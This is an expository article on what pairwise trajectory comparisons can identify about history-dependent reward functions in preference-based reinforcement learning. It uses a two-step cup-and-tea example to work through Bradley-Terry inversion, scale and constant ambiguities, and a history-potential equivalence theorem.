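# What trajectory comparisons can and cannot reveal about history-dependent rewards

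## Rewards that depend on history, and how they are learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program) acts step by step in an environment and learns to maximise its total reward, a numerical signal. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down that signal. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits a reward function to comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two records of behaviour. Earlier researchers had tried this on small problems, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots, using pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same two stages, fitting a reward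 and then training on it, as the standard approach to aligning language models.

Such choices never determine the reward function completely, because different functions can predict exactly the same choices, and no amount of further data will then distinguish them. The ambiguity is greater when the reward for a step may depend on everything that has happened so far, since many more functions can then explain the same choices. Only some of this ambiguity affects what the agent ends up doing.

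### States, actions and memory

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a transition probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and it may use memory. For example, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) defines policies that take the whole past as input, for episodes of fixed length. A trajectory is the complete record of states and actions in an episode, and a history (or prefix) is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its per-step rewards, though some authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor. An optimal policy has the highest expected return,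 averaged over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and in some versions also on the step number. A history-dependent reward may depend on the whole history up to and including the current step. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this reward as r_t(O₁:ₜ, A₁:ₜ), where O₁:ₜ and A₁:ₜ are all the observations and actions from step 1 to step t. That paper also lets the environment's own behaviour depend on the past. The case that matters for fitting rewards to comparisons is simpler, because the transitions are Markov and only the reward depends on earlier steps.

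Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that earns reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and a reward that an agent receives only the first time it reaches a goal. The current state alone does not determine whether the pill is due or whether the agent has reached the goal before. The traditional remedy is to add the missing information to the state. For the first-time-only reward, one extra bit recording whether the agent has already reached the goal is enough to make the reward Markov again. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, use pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a memory state in the same way. Whether a reward counts as Markov therefore depends partly on how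 the states are defined.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) points out that the relevant state may be the entire history, even when the physical state is Markov. This is the main practical argument against history-dependent rewards. With two actions and a single physical state, there are 2ᵗ histories of length t, which is more than a million by step twenty. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as one reason to doubt that fully general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

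### The cup and the tea

The smallest example that shows the difficulty has two steps. At each step the agent either places the cup (action A) or pours the tea (action B). There is one physical state, so nothing in the state records whether a cup is on the table, and there is no chance. The four trajectories have these returns:

| Trajectory | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AA | cup placed twice, no tea | 0 |
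| AB | cup placed, then tea poured | 3 |
| BA | tea poured, then cup placed | 1 |
| BB | tea poured twice, no cup | 0 |

No Markov reward produces these numbers, even one that may differ between the two steps. Suppose it did, with r₁ for the reward of the first action and r₂ for the reward of the second. Then

AA + BB = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = AB + BA,

since both sides contain the same four terms in a different order. But AA and BB add up to 0, and AB and BA add up to 4. (If the reward could not depend on the step number either, things would be worse still, since AB and BA would have to tie.)

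Abel and colleagues prove a version of the result that uses only the ranking of trajectories, so it does not depend on the exact numbers. In their example, the good trajectories take each of two actions once and the bad ones repeat an action, which is the pattern of the logical function XOR. Here AB and BA are both strictly better than AA and BB, so the better pair must have the larger sum, which contradicts the identity above. Discounting does not remove the contradiction, because it only rescales r₂. Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues tested tasks stated as sets of acceptable policies, drawing 200 random sets at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal.

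A history-dependent reward can handle the tea example by giving 0 at the first step, then 3 for pouring after placing, 1 for placing after pouring, and 0 otherwise. This reward needs a memory of the first action, and Haskell's conditions for merging histories show that no smaller memory is enough. Two histories may share a memory state only if, among other things, the evaluator is indifferent between them under every common continuation. Placing has a return of 0 after placing but 1 after pouring, so the two histories need separate memory states.

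### From returns to choices

To learn such returns from choices, one needs an assumption about how choices come about. The predominant one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ a logistic function of the difference between their returns:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(τ) − G(τ′))))

G is the return, and β is the choice sharpness. As β increases, the worse trajectory is chosen less often, and when β is near zero, both trajectories are about equally likely to be chosen. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The model is also called the Boltzmann comparison model.

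With β = 1, the cup and the tea give:

| Comparison | Difference in return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AB over BA | 2 | 0.881 |
| AB over AA | 3 | 0.953 |
| BA over AA | 1 | 0.731 |

AA and BB have equal returns, so either wins half the time. Raising β to 2 lifts the first probability to 0.982.

To fit a reward function, the algorithm starts with a guess, uses the formula to compute the probability of each recorded choice, and adjusts the guess to make those choices as likely as possible (that is, it minimises the cross-entropy loss). The formula uses only differences in return, so adding the same constant to every return does not change the probabilities, as Pukdee and colleagues remark. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards to have mean zero because the data left the position of the rewards undetermined.

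The Bradley-Terry model is a strong assumption that data can contradict. If the odds of AB over BA are e² to 1, about 7.4, and the odds of BA over AA are e to 1, about 2.7, then the odds of AB over AA must be their product, e³ to 1, or about 20. If a person's choices break this rule, no set of returns can reproduce those choices under the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that the model fits if and only if each pair's odds are a ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each item. When this condition fails, fitting still converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between distributions), with more weight on the pairs that come up more often.

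People also depart from the formula in more ordinary ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make errors however large the difference gets. This assumption lowers the probability that AB beats AA from 95% to about 91%. They discarded pairs that people could not compare, whereas Drago and colleagues prefer to keep such pairs and model preferences as a partial ordering in which some trajectories are incomparable. Another alternative is a model without noise, in which the trajectory with the higher return always wins. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats both the noisy and noiseless models, and notes that Bradley-Terry assumes a particular noise structure.

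### Why let the reward remember?

The formula depends only on the two returns, so the reward need not be Markov. Christiano and colleagues mostly used rewards that depended on the current observation and action, with the last four observations as input for Atari, but they mention in a footnote that a recurrent network could let the reward depend on the whole sequence.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, make the case for doing so. A person watches a clip from beginning to end, and what came earlier can colour the judgment of what comes later. They represent this with a hidden state h that accumulates as the trajectory unfolds:

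G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here δ is the rule that updates the memory. The memory may hold the order of events, for example when judges score a gymnastics routine that nobody can formally divide into separate manoeuvres. It may hold the evaluator's mood, as when the owner of an assistant robot wants different things on different days, depending on what has already happened. Or it may hold a bias in how people add up an experience, such as the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its last one. If a person's ratings overweight the ending, Early and colleagues leave open whether the agent should aim for good endings or for what the person would want without the bias, but they argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way.

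Their own experiments show that recurrent networks can recover such rewards, but the labels were returns computed from known reward functions, not comparisons made by people. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses human comparisons. It puts history-dependent rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each step a learned weight. On a set of maze-navigation tasks, agents trained on this model scored 49 on average, against 20 for a Markov reward learned from the same human choices. The gain may not come from memory alone, because a simpler recurrent model, with memory but no weights, scored 24 on the mazes and did worse than the Markov reward on robotic manipulation (69 against 73). Kim and colleagues also fit the weighted sum to people's choices but train the agent on the unweighted per-step values, so the sum the agent maximizes can differ from the one fitted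 to the choices.

### What the data can separate, and what a use requires

Suppose that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that a learner can observe an unlimited number of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes what the learner can then know about the reward by treating a data source as a function f of the reward function. For comparisons, f(R) is the complete table of choice probabilities that R implies. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from this source can separate R₁ from R₂. Reward functions with the same value of f form an equivalence class, and the paper calls the division of all reward functions into these classes the invariance partition of f. A sensible learner will find a reward function in the same class as the true one, but which one it finds depends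 on the learner, since every member of the class fits the data equally well.

A use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of it, say g, and has a partition of its own. Within one of its groups, swapping one reward function for another does no harm. The data therefore suffice for the use when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for every pair R₁, R₂.

In other words, the data's partition must be at least as fine as the use's, meaning that every data group lies entirely inside one use group. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g.

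In the tea example, doubling every reward changes the returns to 0, 6, 2 and 0. Noiseless comparisons cannot distinguish the doubled reward from the original, because the ranking is the same. Bradley-Terry comparisons with known β = 1 can, because the probability that AB beats BA rises from 0.881 to 0.982. The ranking is enough to identify AB as the best trajectory, but not to predict how often a person will choose BA over AA. One can compute the ranking from the probabilities by checking which exceed one half, so rewards that give the same probabilities also give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that any data source computed from another inherits all its ambiguities.

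Data identify a reward "up to" a set of changes if those changes connect all the members of a group and never lead out of it. For the Markov rewards that Skalse and colleagues study, and for comparisons of complete trajectories, the main such change is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. Their definitions also apply when the candidates include history-dependent rewards, which can add members to a group but never remove any. In the tea example, the true reward's group contains only history-dependent rewards. Equal choice probabilities mean equal differences in return, so every reward in the group must give the four returns in the table, all shifted by some constant c. The returns of AA and BB then add up to 2c, and those of AB and BA to 4 + 2c, but a Markov reward would make the two sums equal. A learner restricted to Markov rewards therefore cannot find a correct reward,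 even though infinitely many history-dependent rewards are correct.

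## What comparisons reveal about whole trajectories

Every history-dependent reward that fits the tea data gives the four trajectories the same returns, apart from one constant added to all of them. To compute these returns from the choices, one runs the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. Let P be the probability that an evaluator prefers τ to τ′. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, which under the model equal exp(β(G(τ) − G(τ′))). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

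G(τ) − G(τ′) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the choice. Each choice probability thus gives one difference in return. To cover all trajectories, Skalse and colleagues pick one as a reference and compare every other trajectory with it. This fixes every return relative to the reference, but the reference's own return stays unknown. With AA as the reference, c as its return and β = 1, the tea example gives:

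| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB over AA | 0.953 | 20.1 | 3 | AB = c + 3 |
| BA over AA | 0.731 | 2.7 | 1 | BA = c + 1 |
| BB over AA | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | BB = c |

These are the original totals shifted by c. Every policy produces exactly one complete trajectory per episode, so c raises the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

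### Trajectories as points, comparisons as links

The compared pairs don't all have to include a single reference trajectory. The difference in return between two trajectories is the sum of the differences along any chain of comparisons that connects them. If the return of AB is 2 above that of BA, and the return of BA is 1 above that of AA, then the return of AB is 3 above that of AA, even if nobody has compared AB with AA. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comparisons that give a degree of preference instead of only a choice, and it also relies on a chain of comparisons connecting the two trajectories.

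Connecting N points takes at least N − 1 links, and N − 1 are enough if they form a tree, which joins all the points without closing a loop. Three comparisons can therefore connect the four tea trajectories, but only if they form a tree. Comparing AB with BA, BA with AA, and AB with AA closes a loop and leaves out BB.

Extra links still help test the model, because under the product rule for odds, the log-odds around a loop must add up to zero. Suppose the log-odds were 2 for AB over BA and 1 for BA over AA, but 3.6 for AB over AA. Without the direct link between AB and AA, a learner would put AB 3 above AA and have no way to detect the error. With all three links, no set of returns fits exactly. In such cases, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which scores language models from pairwise choices, takes the scores whose differences are closest to the measured log-odds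 in squared error. Here those differences are 2.2, 1.2 and 3.4, which spreads the mismatch of 0.6 evenly over the loop. The scores are a reasonable summary, but they predict none of the three probabilities correctly.

Some links also take fewer comparisons to measure accurately than others. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) draw the same kind of diagram and look for the tree whose most lopsided comparison is as close as possible to an even split, because the log-odds curve is steep near 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 in an estimated probability shifts the difference in return by about 0.04 when choices split evenly, but by about 0.2 when the probability is 0.953. The best tree is a chain that compares each option with the next in rank, which for the tea would be AB with BA, BA with AA, and AA with BB. They give this as an intuition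 rather than a theorem, for Markov rewards and one step at a time, but the log-odds curve is the same for any set of options. They suggest that the advantage of near-even choices over clear-cut ones, which one might expect to be more informative, may point to a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model.

### When separate constants matter

If the links leave the trajectories in several unconnected groups, each group keeps its own constant. Suppose an evaluator compares only trajectories that have the same first action. The choices show that AB is 3 above AA and that BA is 1 above BB, so the returns are

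AA = a, AB = a + 3, BA = b + 1, BB = b

with a and b both free. In truth a and b are equal, and AB is best. But b = a + 5 fits the same choices, and then BA is best. The agent chooses the first action, so it needs to know which group contains the better trajectory. AB is best only if b − a is less than 2, and no number of comparisons inside the groups can establish that. A single pair that crosses between the groups, measured well enough, settles it.

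If the agent does not choose its start state, adding a different constant to the returns from each start state does not change the ranking of policies. Suppose the agent begins in one of two kitchens, each with probability one half, and evaluators compare only trajectories from the same kitchen. Adding a to every return in one kitchen and b to every return in the other adds (a + b)/2 to the expected return of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. In language models the prompt is the start state, so a separate constant for each prompt also leaves the ranking unchanged. If the agent could decide which kitchen to enter, the constants could change the ranking.

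The general condition is that every policy has the same probability of ending up in each group. This also covers chance events during the episode, as long as the agent's actions don't change their probability. Skalse and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that evaluators also compare trajectories with different start states, which leaves a single constant for all trajectories.

### Without structure, every trajectory counts

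A trajectory that appears in no comparison is a group of its own, and its return could be anything, including the highest. In their 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues conclude that if the reward has no known structure, every trajectory must appear in at least one comparison. For a twenty-step episode with two actions and one state, connecting the million or so trajectories takes 1,048,575 pairs. An evaluator would also have to judge each pair many times to estimate its preference probability.

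The difficulty here is the amount of data required, rather than ambiguity. With unlimited data, the returns of a history-dependent reward are as well identified as those of a Markov reward. But the data would have to cover every trajectory, and for long episodes real data sets cover only a tiny fraction of them. Drago and colleagues respond by assuming a Markov reward, which needs far fewer comparisons because many trajectories share the same steps. Any reward model that scores trajectories nobody has compared relies on some assumption of this kind, whether its designer states it or leaves it implicit in the architecture of a neural network.

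### The scale of the returns

The calculations above take β as known. If β is unknown, the log-odds give only the product of β and the difference in return. For example, returns of 0, 3, 1 and 0 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as returns of 0, 6, 2 and 0 with β = 1/2. The data then determine the returns only up to an added constant and a positive factor. Multiplying all returns by a positive factor does not change which policy has the highest expected return, so the unknown factor does not affect an agent that only maximises reward.

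An agent that weighs reward against something else is affected. In the training of language models, for instance, designers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The agent then maximises

E[G] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's policy π and the reference policy, and α is the price of each unit of divergence. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives the solution for a single choice among options: the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(G/α). The tea example fits this form if one treats each trajectory as an option. Suppose that the reference policy produces all four equally often and that α = 1:

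| Trajectory | Probability with returns 0, 3, 1, 0 | Probability with returns 0, 6, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| AB | 0.81 | 0.977 |
| BA | 0.11 | 0.018 |
| BB | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Both sets of returns fit the choices, but agents trained on them behave differently. An agent trained on the doubled returns strays further from the reference than its designer intended. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that scaling the reward preserves the optimum under plain maximisation but changes it when there is a bonus for randomness.

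Kallus points out that the problem disappears if the designer fixes the amount of divergence instead of the penalty weight α. The policy that picks AB 81% of the time has a divergence of 0.71 from the reference. If the designer fixes the divergence at 0.71, doubling the returns doubles the α needed to reach it, and the policy stays the same. Whether an unknown β matters for a penalised agent therefore depends on which of the two the designer fixes.

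Assuming a value for β amounts to assuming how noisy the evaluator is. One can derive the Bradley-Terry model by supposing that the evaluator perceives each option's reward plus some random noise, and picks the option that seems better. The spread of the noise is fixed in advance, and it serves as the unit in which the model measures reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine what happens when a model learns the spread as well. They want to represent responses that people disagree about, which a Bradley-Terry model can do only by shrinking the difference in reward. In the model they study, each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and

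P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every r and every s doubles, the fraction stays the same. No quantity of pairwise choices can therefore fix the scale.

To fix it, Fang and colleagues add a question about single responses: is this one better than a given threshold? Two thresholds t₁ < t₂ are enough. The share of positive answers at each threshold shows how many standard deviations the mean lies above it. If these numbers are z₁ and z₂, then r − t₁ = s·z₁ and r − t₂ = s·z₂, so

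s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

Suppose AB passes a threshold of 0 in 93.3% of judgments and a threshold of 2 in 69.1%. Then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, so s = 2 and r = 3. The anchors also remove the additive constant by placing each response on an absolute scale, but the unit of that scale comes from the thresholds. Fang and colleagues took their threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so any arbitrariness in those scores carries over to the scale they recover.

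### Why noise helps

With unlimited data, an evaluator's mistakes reveal how far apart the returns of two trajectories are. A noisy evaluator with β = 1 picks BA over AB 12% of the time and AA over AB only 5% of the time, which shows that the return gap between AB and AA is larger than the gap between AB and BA. A noiseless evaluator picks AB every time in both cases, so the two gaps look the same. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noiseless comparisons as the more ambiguous source, but stress that this depends on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. An evaluator with β = 10 would pick BA over AB about twice in a billion choices, so nobody could measure the return difference in practice, even though it is still identified in principle.

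The order also takes more pairs to establish. Someone who chooses all the pairs in advance needs every one of them, because any two trajectories could be neighbours in the order, and only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours ranks higher. For a million trajectories, that is about 550 billion pairs. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the task to ordinary sorting, which takes about 20 million comparisons. Drago and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding bounds for Markov rewards, where the items to sort are the state-action pairs at each step. They also show that omitting one necessary comparison can produce an error as large as the whole range of possible rewards.

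Skalse and colleagues show that scaling a Markov reward always preserves the order of complete trajectories and that other changes sometimes do, but they do not work out exactly which ones. Requiring the reward to be Markov can restrict these changes considerably, because the same step contributes to the totals of many trajectories. In one of their examples, which compares pieces of trajectories of different lengths, taking one action once is exactly as good as taking another twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards.

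An unrestricted history-dependent reward can give each trajectory any return, for instance by giving all the reward at the last step. The order therefore determines the returns only up to a strictly increasing transformation. In the tea example, the returns of AB, BA, AA and BB could be (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 2.9, 0, 0) or (1000, 1, 0, 0).

### When the order gives the wrong policy

None of this matters for the tea as long as nothing is left to chance, because the agent can produce AB with certainty. When chance plays a part, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and the best policy depends on how much better one trajectory is than another. The 2025 paper by Drago and colleagues gives an example with three trajectories, listed here from best to worst, and two policies π and π′:

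| | Best | Middle | Worst | Value if returns are 4, 2, 0 | Value if returns are 4, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| π′ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Both sets of returns rank the trajectories in the same order, so noiseless comparisons cannot tell the two sets apart. Yet π′ is better under one and π under the other, with the switch occurring when the worst return falls below −1. Noisy comparisons with β = 1 would distinguish the two sets, since an evaluator would prefer the middle trajectory to the worst one 88% of the time under one set and 98% under the other.

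Even with the best and worst returns fixed by convention, the order of outcomes does not determine which gamble has the higher average return. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) compares an equal chance of three outcomes with the certainty of the middle one. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.2 and 0, the gamble is better, at 0.4 against 0.2. If they are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the certain outcome is better, at 0.8 against 0.6. The paper avoids this problem by changing the objective so that agents judge a gamble by the outcome at a chosen quantile, such as the median, instead of by the average. The order is enough to find a median, but such an agent ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, which is often what a designer cares about.

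The same difficulty arises when one model has to answer many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100, and the second improves the style on two others, a gain of 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm using only which response won can always select the best available model. This result depends on having a limited choice of models. If one model could give the better response on all three prompts, the order within each prompt would be enough to identify it.

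Comparing policies by having each produce a trajectory and counting wins also does not help. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which develops a method for learning from evaluators with an unknown form of noise, shows that such contests can favour the worse policy. Its example includes a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Both average 1, but a noiseless evaluator prefers the certain reward in 80% of contests. If the gamble's reward rises from 5 to 6, its average is higher than the certain reward, but it still loses 80% of contests.

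Evaluators can supply the missing information by comparing gambles. Suppose an attempt at AB succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends as AA, because no tea comes out of the pot. The alternative is BA for certain. If AB, BA and AA have returns of 3, 1 and 0, the attempt has an expected return of 3p, so an evaluator who judges by expected return is indifferent at p = 1/3. That indifference point shows that BA's return lies a third of the way from AA's to AB's. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility to show that a full set of such preferences determines the returns up to an added constant and a positive factor, even when the choices contain no noise.

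### When the order is enough

Sometimes one policy is better than another whatever the exact returns are. In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues say that π weakly dominates π′ if its expected return is at least as high under every set of returns that fits the order. Checking every set directly is impossible, but they prove that a simple test is equivalent. List the trajectories from best to worst, and let d(i) and d′(i) be the probabilities that π and π′ give to the i-th trajectory. Then π weakly dominates π′ if and only if

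d(1) + … + d(n) ≥ d′(1) + … + d′(n) for every n

π dominates π′ if, for every n, π is at least as likely as π′ to produce one of the n best trajectories. Dominance is strict if π is more likely to do so for at least one n.

To see why the test works, write D(n) for the left side minus the right side, and G(i) for the return of the i-th trajectory. With N trajectories, rearranging the sum of expected returns gives

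value of π − value of π′ = Σ (G(n) − G(n + 1)) · D(n), for n from 1 to N − 1

Every gap G(n) − G(n + 1) is positive because the list is ordered from best to worst. If no D(n) is negative, the total cannot be negative. If some D(n) is negative, a large enough gap at that n makes the total negative, so π′ is better.

In the example with three trajectories, the running totals are 0.5, 1 and 1 for π, and 0.8, 0.8 and 1 for π′. Each policy is ahead at one point, so neither dominates. Drago and colleagues give a second example with four trajectories, in which π has probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and π′ has 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1 for π, and 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 for π′. π is ahead after the best two trajectories but behind after the third. If the returns are 4, 3, 2 and 1, π's expected return is 0.2 higher than π′'s. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, it is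 0.4 lower, because the gap between the third and fourth returns is much larger.

The test also shows why the order is enough when outcomes don't depend on chance. A policy that is certain to produce the best trajectory has a running total of 1 from the start, so no other policy's total can ever exceed it. When outcomes do depend on chance, there may be no policy that dominates all the others, and the order can then rule out some policies but can't identify the best one.

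The test takes a number of operations proportional to the number of trajectories. It becomes much harder if evaluators leave some pairs unranked, because π must then pass it for every complete ranking consistent with their answers. There can be up to N! such rankings, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists.

### What if the choices are not logistic?

Noisy choices reveal more than the order only because error rates can be converted into distances, and that conversion assumes a logistic curve. If the true curve has another shape, the distances will be wrong. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) uses simulations to compare the usual logistic fit with a flexible method that doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. When the noise was logistic with the assumed spread, the logistic fit was mostly more accurate. When the noise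 was normal, or logistic with a different spread, the logistic fit's bias for one item's score exceeded 0.16, while the flexible method's bias was close to zero. Noise with the right shape but a different spread changes only the scale of the distances, so not all of this error would affect a plain optimum.

Kallus shows that much of the information survives even if the curve is unknown. Suppose that P = F(G(τ) − G(τ′)), where F is some increasing function, and that two different sets of returns both explain the choices. A larger difference under one set must then be a larger difference under the other, so an increasing function m converts one into the other. But differences add up along a chain: the gap from τ₁ to τ₃ is the gap from τ₁ to τ₂ plus the gap from τ₂ to τ₃. The function m therefore has to satisfy

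m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

If the options vary enough for u and v to cover a continuous range, the only increasing functions with this property are those that multiply by a positive constant. The comparisons then determine the returns up to scale and an additive constant, just as with a logistic curve and unknown β.

The four tea trajectories are not varied enough to determine the relative values of AB and BA when the curve F is unknown. We can set the value of AA to 0 and call the values of AB and BA x and y. The choice probabilities are 0.953 for AB over AA, 0.881 for AB over BA and 0.731 for BA over AA. Without knowing F, we can conclude only that x > x − y > y > 0, so y is between 0 and x/2. With the unreliable pot, attempting AB is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds y/x. If we know only the order of the trajectories, this threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The choice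 probabilities narrow it to between 0 and 1/2, and if F is logistic, it is exactly 1/3. An agent whose attempts succeed 60% of the time can therefore go ahead without knowing F, but one whose attempts succeed 40% of the time has to assume that F is logistic.

Allowing the curve to be unknown does not answer an objection from Whitfill and Slocum. Suppose the responses in one pair differ by an obvious spelling mistake, and those in another by dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model will treat the two improvements as about equally important. But error rates measure how easily people can tell which response is better, which need not match how much the difference matters. Kallus's argument still requires a single curve F for all pairs. If spelling mistakes are easy to spot and medical errors are not, no such curve exists,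 and even unlimited choices will not show how much each difference matters.

The evidence so far on how often this happens is mixed. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The answers were more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the model makes an assumption about the noise within each pair, not about how the true differences are spread across pairs, so this finding does not contradict it. In a more informative test, a model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. A model trained on the same kind of answer it has to predict should have some advantage, but the size of the gap suggests that the payments contain information about importance that the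 choices had not supplied. Part of the reason may be that preference data sets typically contain just one choice per pair, whereas inverting the logistic formula assumes unlimited repetition.

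## Changes to the reward that leave every total unchanged

Once comparisons have fixed the returns of all complete trajectories, apart from the common constant, it remains to find every reward function that produces those returns. For the tea, this takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the reward for placing the cup at the first step, and q the reward for pouring the tea at the first step. Both numbers can be anything. Each second-step reward then has to make up the difference between the first reward and the trajectory's total:

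| Trajectory | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | p | −p | 0 |
| AB | p | 3 − p | 3 |
| BA | q | 1 − q | 1 |
| BB | q | −q | 0 |

The reward that is zero until the second step has p = q = 0. With p = 3 and q = 1, placing the cup first gives 3, after which pouring gives 0 and placing the cup again gives −3. With p = −100, placing the cup first gives −100 and pouring next gives 103. An evaluator with β = 1 picks AB over BA 88% of the time under all of these rewards.

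### The history-potential theorem

The same thing happens in any task with finite episodes. The history h₀ contains only the start state, and hₜ is the history after t steps, including the state that the last action led to. A history-dependent reward r assigns r(hₜ) to step t, so the return of a trajectory with T steps is r(h₁) + … + r(h_T). A history potential Φ assigns a number to each history, with Φ(h₀) = 0.

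Theorem: two history-dependent rewards r and r′ are return-equivalent if and only if there is a history potential Φ such that

r′(hₜ) = r(hₜ) + Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁) at every step,

and Φ has the same value c at every complete trajectory.

To prove one direction, suppose that such a Φ exists. The changes in reward along a trajectory then sum to Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀) = c, because each intermediate value Φ(hₜ) is added at step t and subtracted at step t + 1. Every trajectory's return is therefore c higher under r′ than under r.

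For the other direction, suppose that every return under r′ is c higher than under r. Define Φ(hₜ) as the accumulated difference between the two rewards on the way to hₜ:

Φ(hₜ) = [r′(h₁) − r(h₁)] + … + [r′(hₜ) − r(hₜ)]

A history contains its own past, so only one path leads to it and the sum defining Φ has only one possible value. From one step to the next, Φ changes by r′(hₜ) − r(hₜ), as the theorem requires. At a complete trajectory, Φ is the difference between the two returns, which is c.

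In the tea example, changing p and q from 0 to any other values corresponds to setting Φ(A) = p and Φ(B) = q, with Φ = 0 at all four complete trajectories. Also adding c to every second-step reward shifts all the totals by c.

The proof treats each trajectory separately, so it also holds when the environment is random and histories branch on its outcomes as well as on the agent's actions. A history that can never occur contributes to no return, so its reward can be anything. Episodes may also differ in length, as long as the record shows when each one has ended, so that no complete trajectory is also the beginning of a longer one.

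Adding the same amount δ to the reward of every step corresponds to Φ(hₜ) = δt, and its effect depends on episode length. If all episodes have T steps, Φ ends at δT in every episode and the choices stay the same. If some episodes are longer, they gain more, and comparisons can reveal the difference.

The second half of the proof does not use the assumption about returns until the last step of constructing Φ. Any two history-dependent rewards therefore differ by the changes of some history potential, and only the condition on the potential's end values separates return-equivalent rewards from other pairs. For example, doubling the tea rewards when p = q = 0 corresponds to a potential that ends at 0 for AA, 3 for AB, 1 for BA and 0 for BB. These end values are not all equal, so the doubled reward is not return-equivalent to the original.

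If β is unknown, a reward fits the comparisons exactly when it equals λ·r, for some λ > 0, plus the change at each step in a history potential that has the same value at the end of every trajectory.

### Several start states

When an episode can begin in several states, the histories form a separate tree for each start state. If evaluators also compare trajectories that begin in different states, the theorem holds unchanged, with Φ = 0 at every start and the same c at every end. Otherwise, each start state has its own constant. In the example with two kitchens, each kitchen has its own p and q, plus one constant shared by both kitchens if evaluators have compared trajectories across them, or one constant for each kitchen if they haven't.

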